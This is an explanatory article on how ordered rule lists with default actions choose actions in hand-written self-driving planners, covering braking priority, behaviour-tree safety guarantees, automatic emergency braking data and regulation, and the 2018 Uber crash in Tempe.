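# Rule order and default actions in hand-written self-driving software

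## How an ordered list of driving rules chooses an action

A self-driving car's software turns sensor readings into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers usually divide this software into stages, and the planner is the stage that decides what the car does next. Some planners are neural networks trained on recorded driving. Others consist of hand-written rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". The simplest way to organise these rules is to put them in a list whose order determines which rule the car follows when two apply at once.

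According to *Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles Using a Hierarchical Behavior-Based Arbitration Scheme* (2020), finite state machines chose the manoeuvres for most of the cars that succeeded in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 race for driverless cars through a mock town, or in later test drives on public roads. A finite state machine keeps the car in one named mode at a time, such as lane-keeping or yielding, and switches mode when a hand-written condition becomes true. An ordered rule list is simpler. It has no modes, so each decision depends only on current facts and the order of the rules.

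### The loop

Perception software turns measurements from cameras, radar and laser scanners into facts, such as a van 30 metres ahead moving at 36 km/h, a red traffic light, or a person at the kerb. The planner checks its rules against these facts and chooses one action, which control software converts into pedal and wheel positions. The cycle repeats as the car moves.

How often the software chooses an action varies with the system. *μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) uses Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's planner runs about once every 100 milliseconds, in which time a car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 metres. The chosen action is usually more than a single press of the brake. In Autoware, another open-source driving system, the planner sends the control software a path with a speed for each point on it. Autoware's *Planning component design*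 gives the usual length as ten seconds, with a point every tenth of a second. A planner that runs ten times a second replaces such a path long before the car reaches the end of it.

### Six rules and three moments on the road

The following list, the six-rule program, is an invention for illustration. No real car runs it.

1. If the time to collision is under 1.5 seconds, brake fully.
2. If there is a red light or a stop sign ahead, stop at the line.
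3. If a person is at a crossing, yield.
4. If there is a slower vehicle ahead, follow it at a safe gap.
5. If the lane is blocked and the next lane is clear, change lane.
6. Otherwise, keep the lane at the speed limit.

Time to collision is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it, so an object 30 metres away with a closing speed of 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 3 seconds. In rule 4, a "slower vehicle" is one that is moving, and a parked vehicle counts as a blocked lane.

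Each line is a rule, which programmers also call a clause. A rule's condition is its guard, and the planner can apply the rule only when its guard is true. Several guards may be true at once, so the planner uses first-match order, checking the rules from the top and applying only the first one whose guard is true. Rule 6 has no guard. It is the default rule, which the planner applies when no other rule's guard is true.

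Suppose the car is driving at the 50 km/h limit and comes up behind the van, which is 30 metres ahead and doing 36 km/h. The closing speed is 14 km/h, or 3.9 metres per second, so the time to collision is 7.7 seconds. The guard of rule 1 is false. There is no light or crossing, so the guards of rules 2 and 3 are false too. The guard of rule 4 is true, so the car slows down and follows the van, and rules 5 and 6 have no effect. When the van turns into a side street, no guard is true on the next pass through the list, so the default rule brings the car back up to 50 km/h.

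When the light is red and someone is on the crossing beyond the stop line, the guards of rules 2 and 3 are both true. Rule 2 is higher, so the car stops at the line, which also protects the person. If the light turns green while the person is still halfway across, the guard of rule 2 becomes false. Rule 3 is now the first rule whose guard is true, so the car stays where it is. These two rules, in a sensible order, cover this case without a separate rule for a slow walker at a green light.

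The third moment is a delivery van parked in the lane, 60 metres ahead. Time to collision is 4.3 seconds and the next lane is clear, so rule 5 steers the car round the van. If there is a bus in the next lane, however, one of rule 5's two required conditions is false, and the default rule applies instead. It keeps the car in its lane at the speed limit, heading straight for the van. The car holds 50 km/h until it is 21 metres away, where the time to collision drops below 1.5 seconds and rule 1 brakes fully. The person who wrote the list presumably wanted the car to slow down early and wait behind the van, but forgot to include a rule for that.

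There is a compact way to state what the order contributes. Write $G_1$ to $G_5$ for the five guards. Rule 4 acts when

$$G_4 \wedge \neg G_1 \wedge \neg G_2 \wedge \neg G_3,$$

that is, when its own guard is true and every guard above it is false. Every rule carries the negations of all the guards above it, without anyone having typed them. Five guards, each true or false, allow 32 combinations. Rule 1 acts in 16 of them, rule 2 in 8, rule 3 in 4, rule 4 in 2, and rules 5 and 6 in one each. These counts are not frequencies. On a quiet road the single combination that leaves everything to the default rule may last for most of the trip.

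### The same list in three notations

In an everyday programming language the six-rule program is an if/else chain:

```python
if time_to_collision < 1.5:
    brake_fully()
elif red_light or stop_sign:
    stop_at_line()
elif person_at_crossing:
    yield_to_person()
elif slower_vehicle_ahead:
    follow_at_safe_gap()
elif lane_blocked and next_lane_clear:
    change_lane()
else:
    keep_lane_at_speed_limit()
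```

The word `elif` means "else if", so the computer tests its condition only if every condition above it was false. The final `else` is the default rule.

Published code for simulated cars is structured in much the same way. In Radar Lab's *BehaviorAgent API*, the documentation of a driving agent for simulation, each planning step first checks for a hazard. If it finds one, it returns an emergency stop; otherwise, normal planning starts. A separate function sets the car's speed behind another vehicle. The car brakes hard if the gap is under 2 metres, matches the other vehicle's speed if the gap is under 4, and otherwise drives freely. The second condition, "under 4 metres", is also true at 1 metre, but it takes effect only between 2 and 4 metres because the function checks the 2-metre condition first.

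OpenCDA's *Class Design* describes a research framework built on the driving simulator CARLA. The framework's cases come in this order: destination reached, red light, lane change, car following, then a "normal mode" for everything else. The six-rule program puts car following before lane changes, so its car would stay behind a slow tractor indefinitely instead of passing it. OpenCDA's red-light case also has an exception that rule 2 lacks. The code can mark a light as one to ignore once the car is in the junction, because stopping there is dangerous.

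In Prolog, a language in which a program is a set of logical statements, the list becomes six clauses:

```prolog
action(brake_fully)  :- time_to_collision(T), T < 1.5, !.
action(stop_at_line) :- ( red_light ; stop_sign ), !.
action(yield)        :- person_at_crossing, !.
action(follow)       :- slower_vehicle_ahead, !.
action(change_lane)  :- lane_blocked, next_lane_clear, !.
action(keep_lane).
```

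The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a semicolon means "or". Prolog tries clauses from the top, as the chain does, but if a later part of the program rejects the first answer, Prolog goes back and looks for another further down. The exclamation mark, called the "cut", prevents this. Without it, a program that requested another answer after receiving `brake_fully` could get `keep_lane`.

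Even with the cuts, the result depends on how the query is written. The query `action(A)` returns the first matching action. The query `action(keep_lane)` checks whether keeping the lane is acceptable, and it always succeeds, even half a second before a crash. Prolog skips the first five clauses because they are for other actions, so even a well-ordered list can give a bad answer to this query.

The third notation was made for robots. In 1994 the Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson, in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*, proposed a form of program that he called a teleo-reactive sequence: an ordered list of condition-action pairs that the robot checks continuously. The six-rule program looks like this in his style, with T for a condition that is always true:

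```
time to collision < 1.5 s            →  brake fully
red light or stop sign               →  stop at the line
person at crossing                   →  yield
slower vehicle ahead                 →  follow at a safe gap
lane blocked and next lane clear     →  change lane
T                                    →  keep the lane at the speed limit
```

Unlike an if/else chain that runs once, an ordered list of driving rules is checked repeatedly. An action such as "follow" has no built-in end. It continues for as long as its condition is the first true one in the list, and the action changes when another condition takes that place. Nilsson's shortest example steers a robot to a point: if it is at the point, do nothing; if it is facing the point, move; otherwise, rotate. If the robot is pushed off course, the second condition becomes false, so the robot rotates until it faces the point again. The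 program needs no separate code for being pushed. Nilsson ran such lists as ordinary conditional statements in LISP, executing a very short piece of the action and then evaluating the whole statement again. A planner with a 100-millisecond cycle works the same way.

A program scans driving rules of this kind from the top and constantly rechecks them, as in Nilsson's sequences. The final T also makes the list complete in Nilsson's sense, since some condition is then always true. In Nilsson's sequences, however, the top condition is the goal, and each action lower down is supposed to bring about some condition above it. He relies on this structure to argue that the robot will reach its goal if its sensors and actions work. His argument does not apply to the driving rules, because the top condition in the six-rule program is an imminent collision rather than a goal.

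Constant rechecking can also make the car alternate between braking and accelerating, as it does in the example of the parked van with the bus alongside. Assuming full braking of 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on dry asphalt, rule 1 begins to act 21 metres from the van. After about half a second, the car has slowed to 36 km/h and is 15 metres away, which is again 1.5 seconds at that speed. The guard of rule 1 becomes false, so the default rule speeds the car up for about a tenth of a second, until rule 1 takes over again. This cycle repeats as the car approaches the van's bumper.

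Nilsson assumes that his robot's conditions have some hysteresis, meaning that a condition, once true, stays true until the measurement has moved well past the threshold. If rule 1 started at 1.5 seconds and stopped only at 3, the car would brake to 11 km/h, 9 metres from the van, and then the default rule would speed it up again. Hysteresis reduces the rapid switching between rules, but the list still has no rule for waiting.

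Nilsson had a related problem when he tested his programs on simulated robots and on a small real one that followed walls and corridors. Such programs recover so well from disturbances that they work fairly well even with mistakes in them, and the mistakes appear later, when a larger program depends on the faulty one. Someone who watched the six-rule car brake for the parked van might easily think it had handled the van.

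### Who wins, and what comes first

"Order" in such a program can mean precedence, which is the rule the program follows when two guards are true, or timing, which is the sequence in which the computer evaluates the guards. An if/else chain combines the two, since the top rule is evaluated first and also takes precedence. Nilsson's formalism separates them by asking the reader to imagine an electrical circuit that computes all the conditions continuously and uses the ranking only to select an action.

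The precedence of the rules affects how the car drives. If rules 2 and 4 were swapped, following a slower vehicle would take priority over stopping at a red light. A car behind a slower van that crossed the junction as the light changed would then follow it through the red. Evaluating the guards in a different order doesn't change the car's behavior, as long as the ranking stays the same and the software stores all the results before choosing an action.

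Evaluating the list also takes very little time. The perception software has already done the heavy computation, so the planner only has to make a handful of comparisons between stored values, which take a computer millionths of a second. Waiting for the next planning cycle causes a far longer delay. Wang and colleagues found that Apollo took an average of 108.5 milliseconds in simulation to act on a new speed command, mostly because of this wait. The delay is the same wherever the rule is in the list, and a car at 50 km/h travels a metre and a half in that time.

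Nilsson says the major limitation of his method is that a program that evaluates every condition does a lot of unnecessary computing. He recommends it only where events are slow compared with the computation. If a condition required predicting the movements of every car in the next lane, checking it might take too long, and a braking rule that had to wait for the result would act too late. Radar Lab's agent avoids the problem by checking for hazards before it plans anything. Autoware goes further and puts emergency braking outside the planner, in the control software, where it uses raw obstacle measurements and has to function even when the perception software fails.

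### Programs that do not use first-match order

Some systems do not use a fixed ranking. μDrive, the language that Wang and colleagues designed, lets a rider adjust the settings of Apollo's planner with hand-written rules. Each rule has an event that starts it, optional conditions, one or more actions, and optionally an event that ends it. One example rule starts when the car detects another vehicle at night. It switches the headlights to low beam and lowers the maximum speed by 5 km/h until no vehicle is in view. Many rules can be in force together, and their order in the file does not determine their priority.

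Wang and colleagues give two inconsistent accounts of what happens when μDrive rules conflict. Their explanation of the language implies that the newest rule wins. It describes a rule that sets a maximum of 45 km/h at a 50 km/h sign and stays in force until a later rule overrides it, where "later" means later in time. Under their formal definition, the oldest rule wins. A new rule does not take effect if it would change a value set by a rule already in force, and only a live command from the driver can displace the earlier rule. A second rule meant to set 27 km/h at a 30 km/h sign would therefore never start, because the 45 km/h rule has no event to end it.

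For most purposes, Autoware's planner combines the results of its modules for traffic lights, crosswalks, obstacles and other concerns instead of choosing one. Each stage of the pipeline adds to the path and speeds from earlier stages. This helps when another car is already waiting at a red light. In the six-rule program, only rule 2 acts, and it aims for the stop line even though the waiting car is in the way. Moving rule 4 above rule 2 does not help, because a stationary car does not count as a "slower vehicle", and that order causes other problems, as the van at the junction showed. A planner that considers both the light and the obstacle can stop behind the waiting car. Radar Lab's agent does something similar on a small scale when it computes separate speed limits for the road, the obstacles and the curve ahead and drives at the lowest.

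### Where hand-written planners stand in 2026

Hand-written planners are still the usual choice in open-source driving software. According to its documentation, Autoware uses a rule-based planner by default and offers a learned one, the Diffusion Planner, as a setting. The learned planner replaces the part that produces the car's path and speed, while the route planning and a final check of the path stay in place. Simulation research also relies on hand-written planners. *A Simple Rule-Based Behavioral Planner for Urban Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2026), an April preprint that has not been peer reviewed, presents one for lane keeping, car following and cautious yielding at intersections, with time to collision among its risk checks. The planner is intended as a transparent baseline for testing and is not meant to beat the best existing methods. The paper's claim that many practical driving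 functions still depend on simple modules is plausible, but the abstract gives no count.

Researchers broadly agree that learned planners became more common because hand-written rules are inflexible. *TrafficSignBench* (2026), which tests whether planners obey traffic signs, describes hand-written rules as easy to interpret but hard to extend to complex or unfamiliar scenes, and learned planners as flexible but not explicitly bound by traffic law. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, also reports that rule-based planners lost favour because they were rigid. It adds that they are returning in hybrid systems, some of which use rules to check or override another planner's output.

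The 2020 paper on arbitration presents a different view of interpretability. It found finite state machines unsuitable for complex driving, partly because it becomes hard to explain why the car is doing what it does. Both views are probably right, but for programs of different sizes. Anyone can read six rules and tell which one acted, but with several hundred, an engineer may need a day to work out why the car braked. Each rule applies only when the conditions of all the rules above it are false, and the rule itself doesn't state this.

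There is much less evidence about cars that companies sell or run as taxis. Those companies describe how their cars behave but seldom publish the code, so an outsider who reads about a crash can often tell what kind of decision went wrong but not whether a hand-written rule or a trained network made it.

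## Why braking for an imminent collision is placed first

The six-rule program starts with full braking for a collision less than 1.5 seconds away, and Radar Lab's simulated driver also checks for hazards before it plans anything. The reasoning behind this order is short enough to write out as premises:

1. Only one action can control the car at a time.
2. Of all the things the rules deal with, a collision is the worst outcome and the hardest to undo.
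3. An imminent collision also leaves the least time to act.
4. When a collision is imminent, braking is seldom worse than what another rule would do.
5. Therefore, no other rule may pre-empt braking.

In first-match order every rule can pre-empt the rules below it, so braking goes to the top.

The premise of a single action describes the program rather than the car, which can brake and steer at once. A ranking is less necessary in a planner that combines the results of its modules, as Autoware's mostly does.

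A collision is the worst outcome because no later pass through the list can undo it. Waiting behind a tractor delays the car by a few minutes, and stopping a metre past the line at a red light may result in a fine. The red-light rule also exists largely to prevent collisions. However, running a red light might lead to a crash, whereas the guard of rule 1 is true only when the car will hit something within 1.5 seconds unless somebody changes speed or direction.

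### A person 20 metres ahead

Suppose the car is doing 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a person steps out between parked cars, 20 metres ahead and nowhere near a crossing. Further up the road there is another car, doing 12 m/s. The time to collision with the person is 20/15 = 1.33 seconds, so the guard of rule 1 is true. Full braking at 8 m/s² stops the car in

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{15^2}{2 \times 8} = 14.1 \text{ metres},$$

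which is 5.9 metres short of the person. Those 5.9 metres are also the car's entire allowance for delay. At 15 m/s they last 0.4 seconds, or about four planning cycles. With a red light 60 metres away, by comparison, the car could wait three seconds before it needed full braking.

Now move "follow the slower vehicle" to the top of the list. Its guard is true because of the car up the road, so the program applies it and looks no further. Following a car that is only slightly slower takes gentle braking, say 1 m/s², and the car reaches the person at

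$$\sqrt{15^2 - 2 \times 1 \times 20} = 13.6 \text{ m/s}.$$

This takes 1.4 seconds, during which a planner with a 100-millisecond cycle goes through the list about 14 times. The braking rule's guard is true every time, but the program never reaches that rule. The sensors and brakes work, and an engineer who tested the braking rule on its own would find nothing wrong with it.

When two rules would both slow the car, the higher one determines how hard it brakes, and that may not be hard enough to avoid a collision. Suppose "stop at the line" comes first, with a red light 40 metres ahead and a person standing in the car's path 20 metres ahead. Stopping smoothly at the line takes a deceleration of 2.8 m/s², so the car is still moving at 10.6 m/s when it reaches the person.

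The order of two rules doesn't matter when both give the same command. According to the documentation of the driving simulator CARLA, its simple driver, the Basic Agent, makes an emergency stop for both vehicles and traffic lights, so the car stops whichever it checks first. The documentation says that a more elaborate driver, BehaviorAgent, reacts to traffic lights, avoids pedestrians, follows cars and crosses intersections, but it doesn't present this list as a ranking. An engineer who used it as one would put red lights above pedestrians. Unless a red light triggered an emergency stop, that order would be dangerous, because the car might brake smoothly for a stop line beyond a pedestrian.

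The figure of 14.1 metres holds only if the brakes stay on until the car stops. As with the parked van, rule 1 as written releases them too early, in this case when the car is still doing 5 m/s, 7.5 metres from the person. Putting the rule first only ensures that braking starts in time, so the programmer also has to write the action as "brake fully until the car has stopped".

### The behaviour-tree result and its conditions

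Robotics researchers make a more general version of this argument about programs called behaviour trees, which arrange a robot's tasks as branches and run them from left to right. Each branch reports success, failure or "running". A Sequence node runs the next branch only after the previous one succeeds, while a Fallback node runs it only after the previous one fails.

The programmer gives safety priority by making it the first branch of a Sequence. The safety branch returns "success" when no action is needed, so the rest of the tree runs. When it has to act, it returns "running", and the branches to its right do not run. *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022) gives an example in which the top node is a Sequence of two subtrees, and the first is a Fallback named "Make sure in safe area". For a car, the equivalent Fallback would contain the test "no collision is imminent", followed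 by the action "brake fully".

According to *Active Inference and Behavior Trees for Reactive Action Planning and Execution* (2020), this construction guarantees that the robot satisfies the leftmost condition before it does anything else. The order does determine which branch runs, but it doesn't ensure that the branch takes control early enough to help.

Colledanchise and Ögren (2017), in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, address this with a robot that must not run out of battery. Its state is its position, between 0 and 100, and its battery level. The robot's job is to drive to position 50 and work there, which drains the battery. A branch called "Guarantee Power Supply" comes first in the Sequence. They prove that the battery level never reaches zero if it starts at 15 or more, wherever on the track the robot starts.

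The general lemma appears in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees* (2018), and *Handling Concurrency in Behavior Trees* (2021) defines the property of "safeguarding" on which it depends. Call the states to avoid $O$, the states in which the safety branch reports success $S$, and the states from which it can still rescue the robot $I$. The whole program stays out of $O$ if:

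- the safety branch, started anywhere in $I$, never enters $O$;
- from anywhere in $I$, it gets back to $S$ in a finite time;
- $I$ surrounds $S$ with a margin $d$, so that a robot which has just left $S$ by less than $d$ is still in $I$;
- the rest of the program moves the state by less than $d$ in one step.

If $f_2(x)$ is the state one step after $x$ when the rest of the program is in control, the requirement on step size is

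$$\max_x \lVert x - f_2(x) \rVert < d.$$

In the proof, other tasks run while the robot is in $S$. A single step can take it out of $S$ but not out of $I$, because the step is shorter than the margin. The safety branch then takes over and, by assumption, brings the robot back without touching $O$. This is useful because the other tasks can be badly written, or can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as they don't move the robot too far between two checks.

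For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the state is distance and speed, and $I$ contains every state in which the car can still stop. At 15 m/s, the edge of $I$ is 14.1 metres from the obstacle. Rule 1 takes over 1.5 seconds from the obstacle, which is 22.5 metres at that speed and leaves a margin of 8.4 metres. The car travels about 1.5 metres in one planning cycle, so the margin is ample, but it shrinks at higher speeds. Rule 1 takes over at $1.5v$ metres and the car needs $v^2/16$ metres to stop, and these distances are equal at 24 m/s (86 km/h). Above that speed, the rule brakes too late to avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, even when it is placed first.

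The lemma also assumes that only the program's own actions change the state, which is often false on a road. If the person steps out 10 metres ahead of a car doing 15 m/s, the car is immediately outside $I$, even though the program made no error. Full braking lowers the impact speed to 8.1 m/s, while gentle following lowers it only to 14.3 m/s. Braking first is still the best order here, although no order prevents the impact.

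### Precedence by wiring

In a rule list, an engineer can see which rule has precedence from its position. This isn't possible with the subsumption architecture, a robot software design that Rodney Brooks and colleagues introduced in 1986. A subsumption robot has layers of simple behaviours that all receive sensor data and run in parallel. The lowest layer might avoid objects, the next might make the robot wander, and a third might make it explore. No central program chooses between the layers, so the builder connects them with wires that carry two kinds of signal. Inhibition keeps a module's output from reaching the motors or another module, and suppression blocks or replaces a module's input.

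A driving program of this kind would probably have braking in its lowest layer, since builders get the basic behaviour working first and add the others on top. Braking still takes precedence if its module inhibits the outputs of lane keeping and car following. But if someone later added the car-following layer and connected it so that it inhibited braking whenever there was a car to follow, the self-driving car would hit the person at 13.6 m/s, as it does when the car-following rule is at the top of the list. An engineer can see this mistake in the first line of the list, but would have to trace every connection into or out of the braking module to find it in the layered program.

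Parallel layers avoid the delay that a slow condition can cause in a list, because the braking module can respond as soon as its own sensor data arrive.

### What crash records show about automatic braking

Ordinary cars provide some evidence about whether braking is rarely the worse choice. Many have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which detects a likely collision with the vehicle ahead and brakes by itself. AEB is like rule 1, with a human driver in place of the other five rules.

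The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. For *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), the independent organisation MITRE linked nine manufacturers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states. PARTS found that vehicles with automatic emergency braking ran into the back of another vehicle 49% less often than vehicles without it. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023.

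The crash reports contain no record of how far each car had driven, so PARTS estimated exposure from the crashes themselves, a method called quasi-induced exposure. Analysts count how often cars strike the vehicle in front ($R$) and how often another vehicle strikes them from behind ($C$). Being struck stands in for time spent in traffic, on the assumption that a car's own AEB has no effect on it. With the subscript 1 for cars with AEB and 0 for cars without it, the effectiveness is

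$$E = 1 - \frac{R_1/C_1}{R_0/C_0}.$$

If cars without AEB strike others 1,000 times for every 1,000 times they are struck, and cars with AEB strike others 509 times for every 1,000 times they are struck, then $E$ is 49.1%. The actual analysis used a regression that also accounted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit. It corrected for model years from 2020 on, because so few of those cars lack AEB that the system's effect is hard to separate from the effect of the car being newer.

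A follow-up on injuries, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), reports reductions of 49.1% in all front-to-rear crashes and 55.3% in those with a moderate or worse injury. Both studies recorded whether a car was built with AEB, but not whether AEB was on at the time of the crash. The figures therefore include cars whose drivers had switched it off, and probably understate its effect when it is on.

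The benefit was far smaller for people on foot or on bicycles. PARTS found that cars with pedestrian AEB had 8.5% fewer injury crashes involving them. The estimated reduction for fatal and serious injuries was 10.0%, but there were too few cases for it to be statistically significant. A car needs the same distance to stop for a person as for a van, so the benefit is probably smaller because AEB systems detect people later or less reliably. A better rule order would not help with that. These figures therefore give weaker support to the worked example, in which the software detects the person at 20 metres and only has to choose the right rule.

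These percentages come from cars with human drivers, so they don't measure what rule 1 adds to a driverless car. Without a distracted driver, the lower rules may leave fewer or different emergencies for rule 1 to handle. The data do support the narrower claim on which the argument rests, that sudden braking prevents many crashes when whoever was in control has failed to slow down.

### The US standard for automatic braking

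In May 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires such braking in new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds, though manufacturers still have years to comply. According to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a car must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h). It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 mph for a vehicle and up to 45 mph for a pedestrian. It must detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives a year and prevent 24,000 injuries.

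At 62 mph, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop, so if the vehicle ahead is standing still, the car has to begin full braking at least 1.73 seconds before impact. The six-rule program, with its threshold of 1.5 seconds, would brake too late to avoid a collision. Braking earlier means acting on less certain evidence, because the driver might still steer away or the other vehicle might move off in the extra time.

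Manufacturers petitioned against the standard. NHTSA's response, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (Federal Register, November 2024), clarified the warning signals, corrected an error in a pedestrian test and rejected most of the other requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, challenged the standard in a federal appeals court in January 2025. The court paused the case in February while the new administration reviewed the standard. The Alliance calls the requirement practically impossible to meet with available technology, according to a Reuters report that Boursorama published as *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

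The main deadline is 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, and to 2032 for small manufacturers. The proposal has a 60-day comment period, and the 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule. However, the title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the change sound final, and Land Line reported it that way in *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*. NHTSA's stated reason is that, in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal "an unnecessary delay", as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*.

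NHTSA is also asking the public for data on false alarms and on the dangers of unexpected braking.

### The car behind

The most common objection to hard braking is that the car behind may hit yours. This can happen if, for example, that car is 15 metres back, also at 15 m/s, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react before braking at 8 m/s². The driver would need a gap of 22.5 metres to stop in time. With 15 metres, the car behind hits the front car at about 11 m/s, shortly after the front car has stopped.

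Even so, braking was the better choice, because the front car would otherwise have hit a person at up to 15 m/s. Instead, two cars with seat belts and crumple zones collide at 11 m/s. If they weigh the same, stay together after the impact and keep braking, they move off at 5.5 m/s and slide another 1.9 metres. The front car had stopped 5.9 metres from the person, so it ends up 4 metres away. The collision from behind is also uncertain, since the driver behind may be attentive or further back, while hitting the person is nearly certain if nobody acts.

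The car could brake at less than 8 m/s² to give the driver behind a little more time, but this would reduce the margin in front, which the car may need if the road is wet or the distance measurement is off by a metre. It must brake at 5.6 m/s² or more to avoid the person, and at exactly 5.6 it stops right at the person's feet. Adding "and nobody is close behind" to the guard of rule 1 would be a mistake, because the car would then fail to brake for a pedestrian whenever someone was tailgating it. Steering round the person is sometimes better than gentle or hard braking, and *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios* (2023) combines steering and braking in simulation.

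PARTS cannot tell from its data how often AEB causes a crash from behind, because its method assumes that AEB doesn't change how often the car is struck from behind. If AEB made those crashes a fifth more common, the true reduction in crashes where the car strikes the vehicle ahead would be 39% instead of 49%. The extra crashes would cancel the benefit if being struck from behind became about a third more common, assuming that a car without AEB strikes others as often as they strike it and that both kinds of crash count equally. PARTS defends its assumption by citing comparisons based on miles travelled.

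The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, counted crashes per registered vehicle per year, so unlike PARTS it did not need rear impacts for comparison. F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say* reports that in 25 states from 2017 to 2020, pickup trucks with AEB ran into other vehicles at a 43% lower rate than those without it. Pickups are not typical of all cars, but this figure is close to the one from PARTS, which makes a large error in the PARTS method less likely.

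The objection is much stronger when the car brakes with nothing in front of it, because the driver behind bears the whole risk and nobody benefits. Land Line describes an NHTSA investigation of certain Freightliner trucks, which began in May 2023 after 18 complaints of automatic braking with no obstacle on the road. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a travel lane. Moving the braking rule further down the list would be a poor remedy. If car following came first, for instance, the program would ignore false alarms whenever there was a slower vehicle ahead, but it would also ignore the person at 20 metres.

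## When the braking rule fires late or not at all

Putting the braking rule first protects people only when the rule's guard is true. If the guard is false while a person stands in the road, the program moves on to the lower rules. In the six-rule program the guard is one comparison, "time to collision under 1.5 seconds", which triggers braking at the right time only if several conditions hold. The sensors have to detect the object. The perception software has to classify it, because a plastic bag and a child call for different reactions. Other software has to predict its path, because the car should brake for a person on the pavement only if she is about to step into the road. The threshold also has to suit the car's speed.

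### A threshold that suits only some speeds

The threshold is the easiest of these to check, because it takes only arithmetic. With a threshold of $T$ seconds and braking at $a$, a car doing $v$ can stop for a stationary object only if

$$v \le 2aT.$$

For rule 1 on a dry road, this gives the limit of 24 m/s worked out earlier. A car doing 30 m/s on a motorway starts to brake 45 metres from a stationary lorry, needs 56 metres to stop, and hits the lorry at 13.4 m/s. If rain reduces the available braking to 4 m/s², the limit falls to 12 m/s (43 km/h), so the rule acts too late even at an ordinary town speed of 50 km/h. A delay of a tenth of a second before the brakes take effect lowers the dry-road limit to 22.4 m/s.

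A threshold of 3 seconds would be enough for the motorway, but in town the car would brake fully for a queue 42 metres ahead, where a human driver would slow down gently. A better guard computes the deceleration the car needs to stop in time, which is $v^2/2d$ at distance $d$, and compares it with a fixed limit. With a limit of 6 m/s², the car brakes 19 metres from the obstacle at 15 m/s and 75 metres away at 30 m/s. Uber's test cars had a guard of roughly this kind in 2018, but it still became true too late because the software had wrongly predicted the obstacle's path.

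### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit. The following timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

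| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | vehicle | no path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | other | static |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | static or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | bicycle | static |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | bicycle | along the left lane |
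| 1.5 | 43.8 | other | static, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path; one-second hold on braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | bicycle | hold ends; alert sounds and car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | safety driver takes the wheel |

The radar first detected the woman when the car was 350 feet (107 metres) away, which was early enough, because the car needed only about 25 metres to stop at 8 m/s². The car slowed slightly in the last seconds, mostly because of a planned right turn at the next junction.

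Uber's software predicted an object's path from its label and its earlier positions. The label supplied a likely goal. For example, a vehicle in a lane would probably continue along it. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, and without them it usually treated the object as standing still. When the label for the woman crossing the road stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the car's. Neither prediction put her in front of the car. The label "other" had no goal, and the software did not count an object with that label as a possible obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path. Two positions a second apart would have shown that she was moving across the road, regardless of her label.

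The NTSB says the design did not consider pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. In its more detailed description, the software gave such pedestrians no goal but could still predict a crossing from their speed if it labelled them as pedestrians throughout. It never labelled this woman as a pedestrian. The six-rule program has a similar gap, since rule 3 covers only people at crossings and leaves everyone else to rule 1.

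If the six-rule program had been driving with Uber's perception and prediction software, Rule 1 would have done nothing until 1.5 seconds before impact, when the woman was partly in the lane and about 28 metres ahead. If the guard counts an object that is partly in the lane, full braking at 8 m/s² would have stopped the car about 4 metres short of her. If the guard requires the object to be fully in the car's path, it would have become true 0.3 seconds later, and the car would have hit her at about 4 m/s. Both results assume that the brakes reach full force immediately.

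### One second without braking

The NTSB doesn't explain how Uber's engineers wrote the planner as a whole. But the emergency response consisted of explicit conditions with fixed numbers, so at least that part used hand-written rules, though not necessarily in a first-match list.

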